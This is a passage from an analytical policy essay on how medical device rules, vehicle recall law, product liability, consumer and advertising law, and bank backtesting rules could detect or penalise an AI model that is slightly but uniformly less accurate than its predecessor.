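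Wong and colleagues found the new version better on every measure, at every threshold and at all four sites. The old version is therefore very close to a uniformly worse model, although the gap is much larger than Model B's. Yet in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. When a 2026 review of many studies criticised Epic's tools, the company replied that most of those studies covered its first-generation models, as Vaidya reported for TechTarget. That is a fair defence of the new version, but it doesn't help patients at hospitals that still use the old one.

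### Lesser incidents under Article 88

European law has a rule for this kind of problem when the software counts as a medical device. Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The AI Act leaves most incident reporting for medical AI to these device rules.

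The regulation defines an incident to include a deterioration in a device's performance as well as a malfunction. A company can therefore count an incident before anyone is hurt, whereas under the AI Act a fall in accuracy is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

The manufacturer must state in advance, in its technical documentation, how often it expects each kind of incident and how severe it expects them to be. Its monitoring plan specifies the statistical method and the period over which it will count incidents. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft by the group that represents member states on medical devices, explains that the manufacturer then compares incidents worldwide with its thresholds. If it finds a reportable trend, it notifies the authorities in the countries where the incidents occurred.

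Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures on X-rays, and its documentation gives an expected error rate of 20 scans in every 100. The company replaces Model A with Model B, which gets 22 in every 100 wrong. Over three months and 20,000 scans, the company expects 4,000 errors and gets about 4,400. Chance would typically move the total by only about 57, so the increase is far too large to be luck. The company can detect it without identifying or explaining the 400 extra errors.

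The company might still not have to report the trend. Article 88 covers only an increase that could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and that has led or may lead to risks that are unacceptable given the benefits. If a radiologist checks every scan, the company could argue that the extra errors do little harm. The company also chooses the expected error rate, subject to review, as with declared accuracy under the AI Act. If it chose 25 errors in every 100, Model B would pass.

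The company can count only the errors that hospitals report. If they report one error in 100, the company hears of about 40 errors in three months under Model A and 44 under Model B, and chance alone typically moves the number by six. The company would need about four years of such reports to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. Checking about 2,500 randomly chosen scans would give it the same chance.

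A sister regulation covers diagnostic tests on samples such as blood or tissue, and it suits Model B better. Its Article 83 also covers a significant increase in expected wrong results compared with the manufacturer's stated performance. MDCG's examples are a test that is less sensitive than documented and a rise in false positives or false negatives. If Model B read tissue samples and its maker had stated an accuracy of 80%, the error rate alone could make the decline reportable. However, the draft is inconsistent about this, since some passages seem to require an unacceptable risk as well.

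### What happens when nobody finds the cause

Manufacturers have to investigate a trend but don't have to find its cause. Under the European Commission's draft *Manufacturer Trend Report Document* (September 2025), a manufacturer that cannot clearly identify the cause must assess how the trend affects the device's safety and performance. If it takes no action, it must explain why the risk remains acceptable.

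Under the draft, the manufacturer also reports figures that AI Act incident reports lack. It gives the number of incidents for the period in which it detected the trend and for the two previous periods, along with the number of devices on the market or another suitable denominator, such as the number of tests performed. An authority could use these figures to tell whether incidents rose because a model got worse or because it was used more.

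Authorities can make their own assessment and require "appropriate measures". The manufacturer might retrain users, change the instructions, redesign the device or recall it. MDCG treats a correction as effective if, for example, incidents fall below the threshold again. The company could similarly replace Model B with Model A without knowing why Model B is weaker.

The company could also try to change the threshold. In its draft, the Commission asks manufacturers to describe any changes to their thresholds that result from the investigation. If the company persuaded the authority that 22 errors in every 100 were acceptable, the next decline would be measured from that rate. The authority would at least know about the change, which it could not expect under the AI Act's reporting rules.

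Neither draft appears to have a final version yet. On 19 December 2025, the group published broader guidance on monitoring devices after sale, according to *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

### How Australia finds weak implants

Under Article 88, the manufacturer does the counting and sets its own baseline. Australia's joint replacement registry does both independently of the manufacturer. Since 1999 it has recorded about 99% of the country's joint replacements, more than two million operations (Zhou, Wall and colleagues, *Data Resource Profile*, 2025). It mainly counts *revisions*, later operations in which a surgeon removes, replaces or adds a part. It includes revisions for infection, loosening, pain or dislocation.

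AOANJRR's *Assessing Prosthesis Performance*, from the registry itself, describes three stages. First, a computer compares each implant with others of its class, using revisions per 100 *component-years* (one implant in one patient for a year is one component-year). It flags an implant that meets both of these conditions:

- its revision rate is more than twice the group's;
- the probability of seeing that many revisions by chance, at the group's rate, is below 5%.

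The implant must also have been used in at least 10 operations, or have had at least two revisions affecting 75% or more of the implants. If one implant makes up over a quarter of its group, the registry leaves it out when calculating the group's rate, because a popular but poor implant would otherwise raise that rate and look normal by comparison.

Suppose the group has 0.7 revisions per 100 component-years. After 1,000 component-years, an average implant would have had about 7 revisions. If a new implant has had 15, its rate is more than double the group's. An average implant would have 15 or more by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so the computer flags the new one. After only 200 component-years, an average implant would have had 1.4 revisions. Three revisions would also be more than double the group's rate, but an average implant would have three or more by chance about 17% of the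 time, so the computer would not flag the new one.

At the second stage, the registry's directors and statisticians look for other explanations, such as younger patients or a few inexperienced surgeons who account for most of the revisions. Most flagged implants go no further, because there are too few operations or staff cannot rule out such explanations. At the third stage, a panel of orthopaedic surgeons reviews the remaining cases and decides which to name in the annual report.

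The registry cannot ban implants, but surgeons read its reports, and regulators and manufacturers can see revision figures daily. *Joint registry approach for identification of outlier prostheses* (de Steiger, Miller and colleagues, 2013) reports that the registry had identified 78 implants or combinations as outliers by 2011. Five conventional hip implants later stopped meeting the criteria, so some of the warnings may have been false alarms. The number identified each year peaked at 18 in 2011 and had fallen to six by 2017, according to the Australian Orthopaedic Association's *Hip, knee and shoulder replacements at all-time high* (2017).

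### The ASR hip

The best-known poorly performing implant identified through the registry was the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. It came in a resurfacing version, which capped the top of the thighbone, and the ASR XL, which replaced the top of the bone. de Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) compared each version with other implants of its class.

| Implant | Operations to end of 2009 | Revised within five years | Other implants of the class | Ratio |
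|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR XL | 4,406 | 9.3% | 3.4% | 2.7 |
| ASR resurfacing | 1,167 | 10.9% | 4.0% | 2.7 |

A surgeon who saw a single revision could not have known whether the patient would have needed one with another implant. By the formula used for the emergency calls, about 63% of the ASR XL's revisions were due to its higher revision rate, compared with 9% of Model B's errors.

A timeline from the Parliament of Australia shows that the evidence built up slowly. The regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), approved the resurfacing version in early 2004 and the XL a year later. The registry's 2006 report mentioned the resurfacing version but found no significant difference. In October 2007 the registry identified the resurfacing version as having a higher than expected revision rate.

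The TGA's expert group of surgeons thought the likely reason for the high revision rate was that the implant was hard to position correctly, according to the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2014). Johnson & Johnson restricted supply to surgeons who took extra training. Fifteen surgeons stopped using the implant and 16 said they would continue, but the revision rate remained high.

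The XL at first seemed to have a specific fault. In October 2008 the registry found a high revision rate only when surgeons combined it with one particular stem, the part that fits inside the thighbone. A year later the rate was high with every stem. The TGA then told the company that it would have to justify continuing to supply the ASR. The company replied that sales had already fallen sharply and that it would withdraw the implant. It took both versions off the Australian market in December 2009 and recalled them worldwide in August 2010.

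The TGA could therefore point to the revision rate and leave the company to defend the implant, without having to prove what was wrong with it. This approach is useful for any product that nobody can repair. In the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2011), the TGA took credit for getting the implant off the market ten months before any other country, but did not mention ordering a withdrawal. The timeline puts the gap at about eight months.

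The cause, or at least a large part of it, was physical. The metal surfaces shed tiny particles as they wore, and some patients' bodies reacted to them, according to the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*. Some patients suffered severe damage to bone and muscle. But if the regulator had waited for a full explanation before acting, more patients would have received the implant.

Even so, about 5,500 Australians and 93,000 people worldwide received one. *Additional Comments by Independent Senator Nick Xenophon* called the TGA "unacceptably slow" because its expert group did not discuss September 2008 registry data until December 2009. The TGA spent much of that time reviewing whether its process was fair to manufacturers. It concluded that the process was fair, but the concern is understandable, since a company accused only of a poor rate has no specific fault to deny or correct.

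### Would a registry catch Model B?

A registry for AI models that used the Australian rule would not flag Model B, because the rule flags only rates more than twice the group's, and Model B's error rate is 1.1 times Model A's. Registries in other countries mostly use a similar cut-off, according to *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety*. Model B would have to get more than 40 in every 100 cases wrong to be flagged, however many cases the registry had.

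The high cut-off makes sense for implants. The registry would need about 91,000 component-years, for example 9,100 patients followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase over 0.7 revisions per 100 component-years. Even then, differences between surgeons or patients could easily explain such a small increase, and nobody can rule that out by testing two implants in the same joint.

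That comparison is possible with software. The sepsis study ran two versions on the same patients, which ruled out differences between patients or hospitals as the explanation. An AI registry could therefore use a much lower cut-off than a registry of implants. It would also have to be faster, because the Australian registry took over three years to name the first ASR, and a provider might replace a model several times in that period.

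### When every reaction becomes more common

Most products have no registry, so regulators rely on databases of adverse events reported by doctors, patients and companies. These databases usually don't record how many people use a product, so a rise in reports may only mean that more people are using it.

One common solution is to ignore the totals and compare the share of each reaction:

reporting ratio = reaction's share of reports on the product / its share of reports on other products

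If rashes make up 60% of the reports on one drug and 30% of those on other drugs, the ratio is 2, which may be a sign that the drug causes rashes. This comparison works well when one reaction stands out, but fails when all reactions increase together.

| Reaction | Reports before | Share | Reports after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 30 | 30% | 90 | 30% |
| Nausea | 50 | 50% | 150 | 50% |
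| Dizziness | 20 | 20% | 60 | 20% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 300 | 100% |

Reports of every reaction have tripled, but each reaction's share of all reports is unchanged, so no ratio changes and no signal appears. If 10,000 people took the drug in each period, reports rose from 1% to 3% of patients. If only reports of rashes had tripled, their share would have risen from 30% to 56%, and an analyst would probably have noticed. The share for nausea would have fallen from 50% to 31%, although nausea was as common as before.

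A uniformly worse model would leave each error type's share of reports unchanged. Suppose hospitals reported Model B's errors as missed fractures, false alarms and wrong measurements. If each became 10% more common, a comparison of shares would show no difference.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how hospitals and companies measure AI devices after they go on sale, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It accepted replies until 1 December.

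The request, the FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), acknowledges that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests may not predict how a device performs in a working hospital. The agency asked which measures people use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. These are the right questions for Model B, but the FDA stressed that it was not proposing any policy. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have turned the answers into a requirement.

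The request is mostly about *drift*, in which a device's performance changes because patients, equipment or medical practice change around it. Replacing Model A with Model B instead lowers performance by changing the device itself. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a company's plan for such changes in advance and attach performance requirements to it. If a plan required every update to be at least as accurate as the version it replaced, the company could not use it to introduce Model B.

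Once a device is on sale, US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, along with any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The US has no close equivalent to Article 88 for a rise in lesser incidents.

These rules apply only to medical devices, and US law excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently check the reasons for its advice. The FDA interpreted that exclusion narrowly in its 2022 guidance, then published a more lenient version in January 2026. It now generally does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense and the software otherwise meets the conditions for exclusion. A sepsis alarm would be harder to exclude, because staff have little time to check its reasons.

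As with high-risk systems under the AI Act, the classification depends on what the software does, so replacing Model A with Model B would not change it. If the device rules do not cover the software, noticing the decline is largely up to hospitals. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the sepsis model on its own patients, but note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without this testing.

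## Vehicle recalls, product liability and consumer law

A driver can hardly test a wheel to see when it breaks, so US law has required car manufacturers since 1966 to tell owners about safety defects. Courts have had to decide whether a part is defective if it fails too often and nobody has shown why.

### The truck wheels case

The leading decision is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. General Motors (GM) had fitted 810,000 three-piece wheels to about 200,000 pickup trucks from the model years 1960 to 1965, and some of the wheels broke suddenly. In 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an accident that injured someone, and the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to investigate.

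GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks with heavy campers. It offered free replacement wheels for the 50,000 or so trucks that carried campers or other special bodies, but refused to tell the remaining owners that their wheels were defective. The government sued, relying only on the number of failures. It submitted sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting every owner known to have had one.

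The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. GM argued that only failures on trucks within the manual's weight limits should count. The appeals court rejected both views and held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes the careless loading and poor maintenance that a manufacturer should expect, but failures from age and wear don't count. If the part is meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to show the failures. The manufacturer can then try to prove that owners abused their vehicles in ways it could not have foreseen.

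The court took "significant" to mean more than a trivial number, judged partly by the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. Even the estimate of 1,503 failures was fewer than one wheel in 500, but the court found the government's evidence clearly sufficient to show a significant number.

GM still won the right to a trial because some of the owners' statements described badly overloaded trucks, but the court thought the government might well win. A plate on every truck listed a maximum total weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds.

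The remedies also suit a product that nobody can repair. Since 1974 manufacturers have had to remedy safety defects at their own expense, and the law lets them replace a vehicle or refund its price instead of repairing it.

### When every car fails sometimes

The same court limited this approach in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988). The government claimed that GM's 1980 X-cars skidded too easily because their rear wheels locked early under braking. NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints, and twelve experienced drivers testified that their cars had swung around without warning. But when GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars, they found nothing unusual about the X-cars' brakes, and no test reproduced what the drivers described.

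The government lost. Wheels should not break in ordinary use, so a broken wheel is itself evidence of a defect. But any car can skid because of rain, worn tyres or a driver's mistake, so the government had to show that the car was responsible. The court did not require an engineering explanation, though it let the trial judge consider the lack of one.

The government also could not rely on the number of complaints. NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. In the next two weeks, GM and the agency received more reports of skidding than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast there had been 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars still in dispute, a rate similar to that of other models NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect.

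The defeat probably discouraged the agency. In 1990 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NHTSA had closed three investigations because they resembled a case it had lost on appeal. GAO may have meant a different case, but its description fits this one.

Model B's errors are more like skids than broken wheels. Suppose a robotaxi company replaces Model A with Model B and its cars crash 10% more often. Model A's cars crashed too, and other drivers caused some of the crashes. Engineers can run both models through the same recorded traffic and count the mistakes, an advantage NHTSA lacked with the X-car. That could prove that Model B is worse than Model A, but the company could reply that its cars still crash no more often than its competitors' do. NHTSA gave weight to a comparison of this kind in an earlier inquiry into the Chevrolet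 Corvair, whose rollover rate was similar to that of other light American cars.

There is some precedent for comparing a product with the same company's other versions. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1977), a case about a steering part in Cadillacs, the evidence included replacement sales six times as high as those for adjacent model years. For Model B, the ratio would be 1.1.

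### What US crash reports contain

In a bulletin, NHTSA (2016) applied the wheels decision to software and self-driving vehicles. When the agency doesn't know the cause of a failure, it relies on the product's performance record and may compare the failure rate with that of similar vehicles.

NHTSA gets its crash counts from a standing order that requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads involving an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system (NHTSA described the requirement again in a notice of May 2026). The reports include details such as the vehicle, location, injuries and circumstances, but not the total miles driven by the company's fleet, so they cannot be used alone to calculate a crash rate. One report can also have several versions, and NHTSA acknowledges that companies have confused the two types of system.

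The public learns less than the agency does. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in which companies had reported that a Tesla driving system was engaged, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them.

NHTSA can get mileage figures in other ways. In October 2025, when it began investigating how robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, behave around school buses, it noted that the fleet had driven over 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. From this it inferred that the cars had probably passed stopped school buses before. The agency used mileage to estimate how often one mistake occurred, not to decide whether the cars crashed too often overall.

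Even with full mileage figures, NHTSA would need years to detect a 10% increase in crashes. Suppose a fleet of that size has two reportable crashes per million miles with Model A, or four a week. NHTSA would need more than six years of driving with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting Model B's extra crashes.

### Has NHTSA acted on a crash rate alone?

The closest case is Avride, a start-up whose self-driving cars carry passengers in Dallas. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. It said all of them involved the "competence" of the driving system. Shepardson (2026) reported that the agency saw signs of "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which could also describe a learner who is bad at driving in general.

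Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles for a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* describes the problem as a system that may make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence". That is narrower than the original investigation, which also covered cars that failed to slow down for stopped vehicles. The company may have fixed that too, but the recall shows how a general doubt about competence can become a specific defect once someone has to write down what the update will repair.

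Other recent cases began with a particular kind of behaviour. NHTSA opened one after a single Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026. In October it began to assess a petition, supported by three video links, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026)). The head of the agency also told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)).

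Identifying the behaviour does not always lead to a repair. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to install software meant to stop them passing school buses, according to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents. Eleven months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 2,900 cars are now under scrutiny.

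NHTSA does not appear to have required a recall of automated vehicles because of a crash rate alone. It has the legal basis to try, but the X-car decision makes such a recall risky. The federal government is working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). Rules about school buses or ambulances would not identify a car that was slightly worse at everything, although a maximum crash rate might.

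### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain uses a broader standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The government must also monitor the vehicles' general performance and publish its findings. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, so it could in principle act on a poor overall record without finding a cause.

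The Act's baseline is a careful human driver, which is harder to beat than an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. But both models would pass if a careful driver had 25 crashes over a given distance, Model A had 20 and Model B had 22. Model B would fail only if Model A had barely passed. The Act is not yet fully in force, and the government still has to decide how to measure a careful driver's record.

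### The new EU rules on defective products

Someone injured by one of these cars will want compensation as well as a recall. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026.) The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

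A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product and how people could be expected to use it. If the product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, courts also consider whether it failed to do so.

Suppose a hospital's software for finding fractures runs on Model B and misses one, leaving the patient with a permanent injury. The patient can sue the manufacturer even though the hospital bought the software. But a missed fracture doesn't prove a defect, because all such software misses some. Showing that Model A was more accurate wouldn't be enough either, because under Article 7 a product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product" has been or is later placed on the market.

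Without this rule, every improvement could make older products defective, and companies would have a reason not to improve anything. That argument is weak for Model B, because the same company released the better product first and then withdrew it, but the directive makes no exception for this. The word "sole" means the patient could still use Model A's record to support other evidence of a defect, such as instructions that continue to promise an accuracy of 80%.

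### Help for the claimant

A patient would normally not know either model's error rate. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its own comparison of the two models. The directive also contains several presumptions, which the manufacturer can try to rebut.

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
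| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product is defective |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

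None of these obviously helps the patient when the model has declined by two points. A missed fracture is not an obvious malfunction if doctors miss similar ones, and the patient still has to show that a defect is likely. The patient would have a much stronger case if the software breached a mandatory accuracy rule, such as the one in the AI Act. The court would then presume a defect, and probably the causal link too, because missed fractures are typical of inaccurate software.

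The manufacturer could respond by giving the same X-ray to Model A. In the earlier example of paired tests, Model A would have avoided six of Model B's 22 errors. For the other 16, the manufacturer could argue that a sound version would also have missed the fracture.

The directive deals better with changes after the sale. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, so it remains responsible if an update replaced Model A with Model B.

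European courts have accepted that a failure rate can matter. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers had a potential defect, a court could treat each one as defective without proof that it had failed. But a claimant must show a clear difference in failure rates. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), an English court applying the older European rules asked whether a metal hip's revision rate was materially worse than that of comparable implants. After hearing extensive statistical evidence, it found that the patients had not proved that it was.

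The directive also covers only death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of private data. A job applicant wrongly rejected by Model B could not claim under it, nor could a business that paid too much tax because of a wrong answer.

### A reasonable alternative design

In many US states, someone who claims that a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is often expensive, since the claimant may need an engineer to design a safer product and show that it would have been practical. It would be easy in a claim about Model B, because the same company had sold Model A and it worked.

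The better version is therefore central to the American claim, whereas in the EU it is not enough by itself. An American claimant would still have to show that leaving out the alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. If Model B is much cheaper or faster, a jury might think the company made a fair tradeoff. If it has no such advantage, the company would struggle to justify even a small increase in serious injuries. The claimant must also show that Model A would have prevented their particular injury, and again, it would have prevented only six in 22 errors.

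Product liability law varies by state. California, for example, also allows some claims based on what ordinary consumers expect. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

### Digital content that performs as normal

Consumer law can apply even if nobody is hurt. The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive covers apps, online services and other digital products provided in exchange for money or, in many cases, personal data. These products must match the contract and have the qualities and performance that are normal for their type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. The company's public statements, including advertisements, help determine what is reasonable.

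If a subscriber shows that an assistant falls short, the company must fix it. If that is impossible, the subscriber can get a price reduction or, unless the shortfall is minor, cancel. Nobody has to find the cause, and for a continuing service the company generally has to prove that the assistant performed as it should. In the invented figures used earlier, however, similar products score 76%, so Model B, at 78%, is normal for its type.

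The directive's rules on modifications suit Model B better, because the comparison is with the service the consumer had before. A company may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, and the company clearly informs consumers. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, consumers can cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

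A company that silently replaced Model A with Model B could therefore break the duty to inform consumers, even if the decline was too small to make anyone cancel. Model B gives 2.5% fewer right answers, which might justify a reduction of 50 cents on a subscription of €20 a month. Few people would sue over that, but it comes to €6 million a year for a million subscribers, and EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people at once. These rules don't protect businesses, which have to rely on their contracts.

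### False claims about accuracy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about how well a product works. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general text, barely better than chance. The company also claimed to have used a wide range of training material, but according to the FTC, the model had been built to classify only academic writing.

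The final order, in August 2025, prohibited Workado from making claims about accuracy without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers. It did not require the company to improve the tool, which was right about half the time. Workado could comply by advertising honestly, and customers could then decide whether they wanted the tool.

The FTC could explain the low score but would not have needed to, because the claim was false whatever the reason. The large gap also made the case easy to prove. If the true figure was 53%, ten texts would nearly always be enough to discredit a claim of 98%. Disproving a claim of 80% when the true figure is 78% would take about 2,500 answers, as with the emergency calls, and the FTC would then have to argue that two percentage points mattered to customers.

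So Model B's provider would risk FTC action if it kept advertising Model A's 80%. If it advertised 75%, or just called Model B "smart and reliable", the FTC would have little basis for a case. The agency has also used human performance as a baseline. It took action against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", because the company had not tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

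The FTC brings these cases itself, but customers can often sue for false advertising under state law, and competitors can under federal law. The table shows who could use each rule against Model B.

| Rule | Who could act | Compared with | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | NHTSA | Mainly similar vehicles | Repair, replacement or refund |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government | A careful and competent driver | Limits on use, or withdrawal |
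| EU product liability | An injured person | The safety people are entitled to expect | Compensation for injury, property or private data |
| US design claims | An injured person | A reasonable alternative, such as Model A | Damages |
| EU digital content rules | A consumer | Normal performance, or the service before a change | Repair, lower price or cancellation |
| US advertising law | The FTC, customers or competitors | The provider's own claims | Corrected claims, sometimes money |

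### Will customers leave a poor product?

Many economists would say that a small decline in quality needs no special rule, because customers can go elsewhere. This argument is serious for AI models, since several companies sell similar ones and switching can take minutes. Programmers who cancelled their Claude Code subscriptions in spring 2026 put pressure on Anthropic long before any regulator could have finished an investigation. Customers can also make choices that a regulator would find difficult. Someone who uses a model to suggest recipes may gladly accept Model B for half the price, and a law against every decline would take that option away.

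The argument works only if customers notice the decline. Few households or small firms will run a test long enough to reveal Model B's two-point gap. In a 1970 paper about used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed that when buyers can't judge quality, they can end up paying only for average quality, so sellers of better products get no reward for it and may leave the market. Rules that require published test results and honest advertising make the market work better by helping buyers judge quality.

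Better information would not be enough when the person harmed isn't the customer. A pedestrian doesn't choose the software in a robotaxi, and a patient rarely knows which program reads their X-ray. Suppose Model B saves one cent on each of 100 million decisions, and each of its two million extra errors costs someone other than the customer $5. The provider and its customers save $1 million between them while other people lose $10 million, so even customers who know about the errors have a reason to choose Model B.

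Reputation and licensing may give outsiders some protection, since a hospital doesn't want to be known for missing fractures and a robotaxi company could lose its permit. These pressures are strongest after a dramatic accident and weak when the extra errors are of the same kind as before and nobody publishes the error rate.

Liability is supposed to solve this problem by making companies pay for the harm they cause. If every victim of an extra error could collect $5, Model B would no longer be worth using. But victims can't tell which errors were the extra ones, many of their losses are purely financial, which product liability law often doesn't cover, and a $5 claim is too small to justify a lawsuit.

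## How bank supervisors penalise inaccurate risk models

Bank supervisors count how often a bank's risk model is wrong, and can penalise the bank for an inaccurate model without identifying a victim or a specific fault.

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold *capital*, money from their owners that can absorb losses. In 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries adopt in their own law, proposed a standard formula for the amount. According to the Committee's overview of the 1996 rules, the industry asked to use its own models instead. The Committee agreed, subject to conditions. This gave banks an incentive to use models that underestimate their risks, because such models lower their capital requirements.

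### Counting bad days

Each day the bank's model produces a figure called *value-at-risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million the next day, that day is an *exception*. An accurate model should have two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

Comparing the model's figures with actual results in this way is called *backtesting*. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), the bank counts its exceptions every quarter over the previous 12 months. The count puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which affects the multiplier that supervisors apply to the model's risk estimate to set the capital requirement. The current version, *Internal models approach*, calls the middle zone amber. It applies a lower multiplier to a different measure of risk,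 but the multiplier rises by almost the same proportion when a model has too many exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Current multiplier | Current increase in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
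| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The committee chose capital increases that would roughly make up for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the model's figure on 2% of days instead of 1%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the loss that the bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 13% larger than the one it exceeds on 2%, so the bank has to hold 13% more capital. By the same reasoning, ten exceptions lead to a 33% increase. The bank ends up with about as much capital as an accurate model would have required, even if nobody improves the model.

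### Who has to explain the exceptions

Under the 1996 rules, supervisors should presume that the increase applies in the yellow zone unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. The bank must document and explain every exception, and it can offer further evidence, such as separate backtests for different parts of its trading business.

The committee grouped the possible explanations into four kinds:

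- The model has a basic error, for example because an overseas office reports its positions incorrectly. The increase should apply.
- The model is too imprecise about some investments. The increase should apply if this bank's model has the problem more than others do.
- The bank was unlucky, or markets moved in a way the model did not predict. This can happen to any model, so the supervisor may waive the increase.
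- The bank lost money on trades it made during the day, which the model does not try to predict. The supervisor should still consider the increase.

The 1996 text is slightly unclear about models that nobody can repair. It describes a higher capital requirement as generally appropriate when the supervisor believes the problem is "correctable". A bank whose model is merely weak might cite that wording in its defence. But imprecision is one of the listed grounds for an increase, and a bank that cannot explain its exceptions has not shown that its model is sound. An unexplained decline works against the bank here, whereas under most of the AI rules described earlier it tends to work in the provider's favour.

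The current rules give banks less room to argue, since supervisors "will impose" a higher capital requirement in the amber zone. A bank can have an exception disregarded if it shows that the loss came from a risk the model could not cover, and that the capital it already held against that risk exceeded the day's loss.

In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model has a problem, because an accurate one would almost never produce ten exceptions. Under the 1996 rules, they raise the multiplier before investigating, and the bank must start improving the model immediately. The committee allowed one excuse, a sudden and lasting change in the markets that causes many exceptions for the same reason, but only in "the most extraordinary circumstances". Under the current rules, supervisors automatically raise the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use the model.

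### False alarms and missed models

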